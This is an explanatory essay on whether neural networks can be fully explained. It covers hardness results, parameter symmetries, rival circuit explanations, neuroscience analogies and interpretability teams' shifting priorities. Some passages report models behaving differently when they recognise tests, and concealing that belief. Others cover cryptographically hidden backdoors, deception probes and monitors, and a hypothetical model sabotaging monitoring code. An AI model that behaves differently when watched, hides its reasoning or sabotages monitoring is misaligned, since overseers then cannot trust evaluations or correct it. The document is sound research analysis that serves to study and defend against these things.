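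The refutation weakens the case for the W[1] assumption. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been true, finding *k* connected points would have been hard in the way the assumption requires. As Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true, but the W[1] assumption now needs other support.

All of these results concern the worst case. The hardness proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles, and training may rarely produce similar ones. Solvers for the formula problem often work reasonably well in practice even though it is NP-complete, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them to look for circuits that explain a network's behaviour on a single input. An explanation also doesn't have to use the smallest possible circuit, so researchers may not need to solve the hardest problems.

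Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes these questions easier, but think the evidence so far is against it, since methods for finding circuits often disagree or give unfaithful results. This evidence seems fairly weak, because the methods themselves might be poor. There is least reason to expect a helpful structure when someone has designed a network to hide something. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to show that a planted behaviour can stay hidden even from someone with full access to the network's parameters.

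## When several explanations fit the same network

An explanation of a network may not be the only one that fits. Different sets of parameters can compute the same function, though they may only be two ways of writing the same mechanism. The part of a network that someone has examined can be compatible with several algorithms, and examining more of the network can rule some of them out. Several accounts of one network can also pass the same tests. If they still pass when a researcher has every parameter, the ambiguity must come from the tests or from the question.

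### Different parameters for the same function

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of ten neurons. If we reorder the neurons and keep each one's incoming and outgoing weights attached to it, the network computes the same function. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and each gives a different list of parameters.

If the neurons set negative totals to zero, we can also rescale each of them. Let *w* be a neuron's incoming weights, *b* its bias (a constant added to its total input) and *u* an outgoing weight. For any positive number *c*,

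$$u\,\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b)=\frac{u}{c}\,\max(0,\;c\,w\cdot x+c\,b).$$

For example, a ReLU neuron with incoming weights of 2 and −1, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3 always makes the same contribution as one with incoming weights of 8 and −4, a bias of 4 and an outgoing weight of 0.75. On the input (1, 1), both contribute 6. The scaling factor *c* is 4 here, but it can be any positive number and can differ between neurons, so there are infinitely many equivalent networks. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering neurons preserves a network's output with any nonlinear activation function, while rescaling does not for some common smooth ones, such as the sigmoid.

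A neuron's place in the list, the size of a single weight and the size of an activation can all change under these operations, so they are of little use as evidence on their own. Other properties stay the same. In the example, the products of incoming and outgoing weights are 6 and −3 in both versions, and each neuron is active on the same inputs and contributes the same amount to the output. Ablation results also stay the same, because setting a weight to zero has the same effect in either version. In transformers, rotating the residual stream or changing the queries and keys together can also produce equivalent parameter settings. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) therefore recommends analysing the space in which all equivalent parameter settings count as one point.

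Reordering and rescaling neurons doesn't create rival explanations, because the resulting networks go through the same steps with different labels and units. It is less clear how many other ways there are to change the parameters without changing the function. For instance, if a neuron is never active on any input, its outgoing weights can have any values. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, reordering and rescaling are the only such changes, and someone could then recover everything else about the parameters from the function alone. But this requires the function's exact values. Two networks that merely give the same answers may use different algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues concluded about the Clock and the Pizza.

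### What one attention pattern or matrix leaves open

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied what a researcher can infer from one part of a network. They chose the task of matching brackets of several types, which has a well-known algorithm. For example, "[()]" is correctly matched but "([)]" is not. The algorithm keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open. It adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack. When it reaches a closing bracket, it checks that the top bracket matches and removes it. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, as they would if the network were using a stack.

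Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer doesn't need such a head. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer works out only the type and depth of each bracket. Under some technical conditions, the second layer can make the best possible predictions for texts of any length exactly when every matched pair cancels out:

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\,v_{\text{open}}+e^{s_{\text{close}}}\,v_{\text{close}}=0.$$

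Here each *s* is the attention score from the current position to one of the two brackets, and each *v* is the vector the head takes from that bracket.

Inserting "()" into a text a million times doesn't change which bracket has to close next. But if the contributions within each pair didn't cancel completely, the total remainder would outweigh the contributions of all the other brackets. After normalisation, the head's output would depend almost entirely on the inserted pairs, and the network could no longer determine which bracket was still open.

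The condition barely constrains where the head attends. The head can attend equally to everything, as long as each closing bracket's vector is the exact opposite of the matching opening bracket's. In "[()", the vectors for "(" and ")" then cancel and only the one for "[" remains, so the next closing bracket must be "]". The head could also give opening brackets three times as much attention as closing ones, if the closing brackets' vectors were three times as long. Wen and colleagues confirmed experimentally that networks with equal attention can learn the task with over 99% accuracy.

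A second proof shows that inspecting a single matrix can't always reveal which function a transformer computes. Setting some weights to zero in a large transformer with random parameters can make it closely approximate any sufficiently small transformer. The construction also has spare layers, which only pass information along and can be at any depth. So for any one matrix in the large network, there are very probably two ways of zeroing weights that leave that matrix the same in both resulting networks but make them imitate different transformers. The proof establishes that such networks exist, but training may rarely produce them.

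In experiments, training does produce varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on texts of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns didn't look like a stack. To measure the variation, the researchers trained each design from 40 random starting points and added up the squared differences between two networks' attention weights on the same text. The average was 2.20 for networks given position information and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output in advance, the average fell to 0.24, which suggests that much of the variation depends on that output.

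Attention patterns that are easy to read could also be misleading. In a one-layer network that had learned to copy its input, the head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. Attending to closing brackets doesn't help the network copy an opening bracket, which it can do through the residual stream.

The balance condition was more informative than the patterns. On texts of 400 to 500 brackets, networks in which matched pairs cancelled poorly tended to be less accurate, and training them to balance the pairs more closely improved their accuracy. Measuring balance requires the attention scores and the vectors together, which fits the researchers' view that their results count against studying parts in isolation but not against studying whole circuits.

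This ambiguity differs from that of a single head whose output is compatible with many attention patterns. In these experiments, the patterns differed between networks and anyone could read them off, but they weren't enough to identify the algorithm.

### Counting explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether several explanations can still fit the same network when researchers can examine every part of it. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is so small that they could try nearly every explanation of a given kind.

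They first looked for circuits by deleting everything outside each possible circuit and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value is consistent with the neuron's activation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

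They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. XOR has many possible algorithms. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". To test a match, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. The two had 159 possible locations in the network between them, even counting only those that were minimal by the researchers' definition.

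As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute more gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

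These totals somewhat overstate the ambiguity. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we call every activation above 0.5 "true", the neuron is an OR gate. If we set the threshold at 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both descriptions fit, but we know exactly what the neuron does, because it simply counts the inputs that are 1. The ambiguity comes from requiring a yes-or-no label. The circuit test is also lenient, and a completeness test like that of Wang and colleagues would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits.

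Méloux and colleagues have only limited evidence about larger networks. They trained a bigger MLP to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had at most three neurons each, and they couldn't search the rest of the network. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why it would.

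### Different circuits that do the same job

Two 2026 studies of language models seem to disagree on this question. In June, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits can look quite different and still do the same thing. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixture. They used three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

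An automatic method found each circuit by removing the connections that hardly affected the output. To compare two circuits, the researchers divided the number of connections in both by the number in either. The average overlap ranged from 0.79 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, so the models might seem to process rare and common words differently.

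Several tests suggested otherwise:

- Connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own.
- Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models.
- When the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with one from a prompt in another band, these models gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

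Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and answering from the table relied on MLPs. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

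Redundancy probably explains why so many circuits work. If either of two connections is enough, a method that removes one connection at a time will discard whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. A small change in the prompts can reverse the choice. Circuits also differed in structure but functioned similarly when models had to match a verb to its subject, though this task had fewer tests. The evidence comes from one family of fairly small models, and the circuits don't distinguish between positions in the text, so they could hide finer differences.

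### Different analyses that reach different conclusions

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how these systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who studied the same network would write compatible documents.

He searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, varying seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search method, the type of ablation, the measure of success and the prompts. Every option came from published software, and he fixed his plan before running the main experiment. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the required standard in 52.3% of them, and the rest produced 7,561 circuits.

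A fixed program then turned each circuit into a simple claim about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether few or many components take part. If $n_c$ of the *N* circuits lead to claim *c*, the share of pairs that lead to different claims is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

This was 73.2%. The most common claim, supported by 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The next, supported by 28.5%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%.

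The disagreement fell to 59.4% when Mahale compared only analyses that used the same measure of success, and no other single choice of method mattered as much. Circuit size mattered more. When he removed size from the claim, so that it mentioned only early, middle or late layers, and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the real circuits do carry some information about the network.

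Mahale also tested whether his circuits were interchangeable in the way Makou and colleagues describe. In 60% of cases, two circuits agreed on whether GPT-2 gets a sentence right, but almost all of this agreement was what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. He concludes that the circuits are not one mechanism described in different words.

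This conclusion is too strong, for two reasons. First, the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and about 18% of all pairs consist of one of the smallest circuits and one of the largest. Such a pair can't overlap by more than 0.1%, even if the large circuit contains the small one. Second, the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names, so they hardly count as explanations of the behaviour.

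The low kappa is harder to dismiss, because it stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits with an accuracy of about 95%. But it shows only that the circuits make their few mistakes on different sentences, which could happen if they share a mechanism and each is missing different minor parts. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found may well have made unrelated mistakes too. In their four larger models, two circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. With average accuracies of 88–96%, circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 79–92%. The evidence that their circuits share a mechanism therefore comes from the transfer and replacement tests, which Mahale didn't run.

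The studies also addressed different questions, since Makou and colleagues kept the method the same and changed the words in the prompts, while Mahale mostly changed the method. Miller and colleagues showed that different ablations test different hypotheses, so some of Mahale's circuits may be correct answers to different questions. That would not help a regulator who reads only the final claim. Still, Mahale's result comes from one model and one task, and one measure of success supplied 52% of the surviving circuits. He plans to repeat the study with Pythia-160M.

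### Stricter tests and repeated searches

One response is to require explanations to do more than fit the network. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between them, since rejecting a quite different explanation because it uses one more neuron seems arbitrary. They favour tests that also require a reason for leaving components out, and explanations that satisfy several independent criteria.

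Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs find. They also recommend testing circuits on one another's prompts before concluding that the circuits work differently. Finally, they recommend keeping only the connections the search selected. Many researchers instead keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, which raised the accuracy of one shared set of connections by 22 to 85 percentage points. Repeated searches can remove accidental differences but can still miss redundant routes.

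### When two interpretations count as the same

Another response is to define when two interpretations are equivalent, so that researchers don't count the same one twice. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets researchers ask whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how they work.

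Their test makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour. It then takes two variants of one network and one of the other, and checks whether the first variant's activations are closer to those of its sibling or to those of the outsider. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation can turn each into the other with little error. If the networks share an interpretation, the sibling should be closer only about half the time. If *p* is the share of comparisons in which it is closer, the score is

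$$1-|2p-1|,$$

which is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when the sibling is always closer.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms. They built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. With 100 versions of each algorithm, the test gave high scores to pairs of networks that used the same one. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how similar two algorithms were.

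Comparing GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task gave an average score of 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier research, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. If the test is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that is too expensive to study directly.

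However, models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which might make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. To run the test, researchers also need to know which components they can safely alter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits for this, so any mistakes in those circuits carry over to their test. A high score indicates only that two networks share an interpretation and doesn't identify which one.

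### Accepting several valid accounts

It may also be reasonable to accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If an explanation is meant to help predict or control a network, two explanations that do this equally well may both be acceptable.

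This works for the neuron that can be read as either an AND or an OR gate, provided everyone knows where the line between true and false is. It also works for two circuits that each describe one of two redundant routes, as long as nobody presents either as the only one. It doesn't work for Mahale's two most common claims if they answer the same question. Someone who wanted to change how GPT-2 small chooses between two names would start with the early layers if they relied on one claim, and with the late layers if they relied on the other.

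## Whether a complete explanation is attainable or needed

Anyone who argues about which explanation fits a network assumes that a usable one exists. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording has given two reasons to doubt this, each with a different co-author. One comes from an experiment on a computer chip, and the other from an argument about how much information a trained network has to store.

### A chip with no hidden parts

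*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Since engineers know exactly how a transistor behaves, this map was enough to build a simulation that could run classic video games. Jonas and Kording could record or disable any part of the simulated chip. They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn how a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out using modules such as registers and adders.

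"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes disabling each transistor in a simulated chip, one at a time, and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 186 others stopped only one game. Transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be misleading to call one of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor".

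Recordings were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they examined was directly related to it. They then summarised the activity of all the transistors as six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of how the chip works, but they explain little about how it processes information.

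Interpretability researchers use methods similar to those of neuroscientists. Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field took most of its concepts and standards from neuroscience and from earlier research on neural networks. Ablation resembles burning or cooling part of a brain, and researchers studying vision were already collecting the inputs that most excite a neuron in 1959. An attention head that matters for one of three tasks may therefore be no more specialised for that task than a transistor is for Donkey Kong when removing it stops only that game from running.

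But engineers understand the chip fully, so the experiment shows only that complete data and these particular methods were not enough. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating one mathematical operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known they existed. Nanda and colleagues had both advantages with modular addition, because the network performed one operation and there was an obvious set of waves to look for.

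A method can also produce an explanation when there is no learned mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. These explanations may not all be false, since a random network still computes something, but they can't be evidence of an algorithm learned in training.

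### What a wiring diagram leaves open

The worm *C. elegans* is a natural comparison, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had a nearly complete map of their connections since 1986. But the map doesn't explain the worm's behaviour, since it shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each connection acts, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how that neuron turns its inputs into an output. Jonas and Kording likewise note that maps of nervous systems usually omit the chemical each synapse uses and how the synapse responds to voltage.

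Suppose the worm's wiring map shows that neurons A and B both connect to neuron C. If either input is enough to activate C, then C computes "A or B". If C needs both, it computes "A and B", and if B inhibits C, it may compute "A but not B". The map is the same in all three cases. Experiments on the living worm can help, and Jonas and Kording note that disabling a single neuron can markedly change the worm's behaviour. However, disabling a neuron has the same limits as disabling a transistor.

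A network's parameter file includes most of what the worm's map lacks. It gives the size and sign of every connection, and the architecture specifies what each neuron does with its inputs. The worm's map is more like a list of which weights are not zero, so it is weak evidence that parameters are insufficient. The chip is a better comparison because its map was complete enough to run the games, yet the standard methods still didn't work.

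### Whether a trained network has a compact description

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that people can understand a system only if they can describe it compactly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Any short list would leave out many rules that matter, so a network that plays Go well probably has no short description.

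More general abilities will probably be even harder to compress, since most of the information in a trained network comes from the world. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, which no one could work out from general principles. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know something about each. When researchers compressed networks that classify photographs, they couldn't easily get below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks were not readable.

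The code that trains a neural network can be less than 100 lines long. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying the network's architecture, training objective, learning rule and the source of its data. They allow that someone may find a better language for describing trained networks.

A large network can still have a compact description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of a linear network with 5,000 neurons and up to 25 million connections, whose activity always stays within six dimensions. Researchers could describe how that activity changes over time without listing every connection. But this network is simple by design, and nobody has shown that a language model has a similarly simple structure.

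The argument about balloons also applies better to a network's contents than to its mechanisms. An induction head can continue a repeated sequence of almost any words, and its mechanism takes only a few sentences to describe. A language model could combine many such mechanisms with a huge store of facts, like the database that Elhage and colleagues compare their one-layer models to. We could then explain how the model looks up a fact without listing all the facts. It would be harder to explain how a network recognises a cat in a photograph this way, because knowledge of what cats look like may be part of every step.

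The training recipe is short only because it leaves out the data, which Lillicrap and Kording admit nobody can communicate in a straightforward way. If we include the data, the random starting values and the order of the examples, the recipe determines the finished network, but it is no easier to read than the parameters. Without the starting values, the recipe doesn't determine which version of a mechanism a network learns. Wen and colleagues, for example, trained networks that differed only in their starting values and found quite different attention patterns.

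The recipe is more useful for predicting how a change in training will affect a network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give the example of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. If developers scale the other settings correctly, they can find the best learning rate on a small model and use it on a much wider one. Simon and colleagues think a theory of training will predict overall statistics like this, but don't expect it alone to explain what a network's parts mean. They think such a theory and mechanistic interpretability need each other, and compare the first to physics and the second to biology.

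### The case for taking networks apart

The hope of a complete explanation depends on whether training produces parts that can be understood separately. Some of the most optimistic evidence comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that Goodfire published in October 2026. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. He found only 2–4% that he and his colleagues couldn't yet understand. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model were interpretable.

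Cammarata thinks researchers mistook neurons' related functions for unrelated ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined two unrelated patterns. He also studied InceptionV1, an older image network that had helped persuade him and other researchers that neurons hopelessly mixed unrelated functions. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable at first, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of them did.

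These percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. The chip experiment suggests a further problem, because the transistors that followed pixel brightness also seemed to have a clear job. We can know when a neuron is active without knowing what later layers do with its output. Cammarata also studies connections between neurons, but an account of those connections would have to cover far more than a list of neurons and their jobs.

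*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to this essay and another Goodfire post, cites the finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. That may be a bigger change than it sounds. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 5% increase in loss made the model only as good as it had been after 27% of its training. The models are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model could still lose some abilities with only a small increase in loss. The reply also points out that one of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations, and a neuron's activations on ordinary text may reveal little about that.

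Another question is whether to look for the parts in activations or in parameters. In January 2025, Chughtai and Bushnaq argued in Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* that methods which study activations in isolation tend to find the structure of the activations, which may not be the structure the network uses. Suppose a network processes pictures of red and blue circles and squares, and its activations form four groups. We could describe the groups with separate features for colour and shape, or with one feature for each combination. Both descriptions fit the activations equally well, so we have to look at the next layer to find out which one the network uses. If that layer responds to anything red, whatever its shape, it uses colour as a separate feature.

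Replying in the comments on *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, apparently one of its authors agrees that the argument is not conclusive. Researchers can also test activation features by changing them and observing the effect on later layers, as Kamath and colleagues did with the names of aunts and uncles.

Sharkey prefers to start from the parameters. He treats mechanisms as the basic units of a network and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Adam Shai replied that Sharkey's argument would read just as well with "activations" in place of "parameters". Shai also thinks that slow progress on artificial networks, where experiments are easy, is weak evidence that researchers don't have the right framework. Sharkey answered that parameter decomposition resembles the existing approach because it is meant to solve that approach's problems,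 and that slow progress in neuroscience is no reason to prefer ideas further from the existing approach. Later results partly support Sharkey, because researchers can remove parameter components from the original network in many combinations and see whether it still works. However, the best decomposition so far fails when an adversary chooses the combinations.

We also can't learn what a network's categories mean from its parameters alone. Someone could learn exactly how a classifier separates type A from type B without knowing that A is a truck and B is a frog. In Ahmed's experiment, Claude used the weights to find the four vehicle outputs but named them incorrectly from memory. To explain why a model did something harmful, we would need to connect its mechanisms to things in the world, which requires inputs and activations as well as parameters.

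### How research groups have chosen

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, May 2025) argued that years of mechanistic work had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. It contrasted Google DeepMind, which had said in March that it was giving such work lower priority, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

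That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and was instead choosing problems that matter for the safety of future AI. For each problem, the researchers look for a similar task on current models so that they can measure whether a method helps.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0%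 to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda thinks the pursuit of near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result.

The example shows that a very simple method can be useful, but 8% is not an upper limit, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers also had to suspect this awareness before they could choose the two prompts. Nanda's team found a similar limitation. Simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting or changing a known concept, but the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of.

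Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. A complete account proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their text. Another is that Anthropic increasingly needs to find out why its models behaved badly in real incidents.

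One method that already helps with this translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, which was necessary because training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the vector, whether or not the network uses the information they mention. Lindsey reports that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

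These decisions are only weak evidence that complete explanations are impossible. Lindsey's reasons have as much to do with urgent problems as with the difficulty of the original goal, and Cammarata's optimistic essay appeared less than two months earlier. Nobody has managed to complete the method, so the usefulness of its results is also untested.

Reasoning models make a complete explanation harder to reach. They write long chains of text before answering, and each randomly chosen token affects everything after it. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team points out that most mechanistic methods explain only one forward pass, so even a perfect account of every pass might not explain the final answer in a way a person could follow. Some researchers instead treat each sentence as a step. They restart the model about 100 times from just before a sentence and about 100 times from just after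 it, then compare how often it reaches the right answer.

Other researchers continue to study parameters. Goodfire has split a small language model into parameter components, and Anthropic still publishes some work on weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) want to identify the unwanted connections that superposition creates, so that researchers can remove them and interpret the rest. They trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. Anthropic's researchers had already found that many connections between features in the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. Ignoring those connections would make the model easier to interpret, but some could still matter on an unusual prompt.

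### Which uses need a complete explanation

Monitoring a model doesn't require a complete explanation of its behaviour. A probe is a small classifier that detects signs of something, such as deception, in a model's activations. It takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Its users need to know how often it makes mistakes under realistic conditions, but not how the model produces the signal. They can also combine it with other monitors. If a probe misses 20% of harmful actions and a monitor that reads the model's text misses 10%, together they miss only 2%, provided their mistakes are unrelated.

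Investigating an incident requires an explanation of one event. DeepMind's team gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw into monitoring code. The model may have done this deliberately or out of confusion, and developers should respond very differently in the two cases. They can look for evidence about what happened in that incident without showing that the model is safe in general. The explanation still has to be faithful, because a plausible but false one could lead them to dismiss sabotage as a mistake.

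How much of a model someone needs to understand before editing it depends on the purpose of the edit. To change how a model completes an emoticon, Bushnaq and colleagues needed to know about only one piece of its parameters, and they could then test the edited model for side effects. Someone who wants to stop a model from being able to explain how to make a weapon has to find every route by which it can produce the information, including any backups.

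Ruling out a behaviour is the hardest case, since a single exception would make the conclusion false. Suppose a model does something harmful after only one of the 125 trillion possible sequences of three tokens. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 125 million chance of finding that sequence. Someone who understood all the parameters might find it without testing it. But a method that keeps only the parts that matter on ordinary text would probably discard the mechanism that produces the harmful behaviour, because ordinary text would almost never activate it.

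Even then, the explanation would have to cover only every input and every part of the model that could cause the harmful behaviour. It could leave out how the model writes poetry, for example. Some behaviours need no explanation. A developer can guarantee that a model never writes a certain token by setting that token's probability to zero. This doesn't work for deception, because the same sentence may be honest in one situation and deceptive in another. DeepMind's team has therefore stopped aiming for proof that a model is aligned and chooses goals that don't depend on complete or highly certain explanations.
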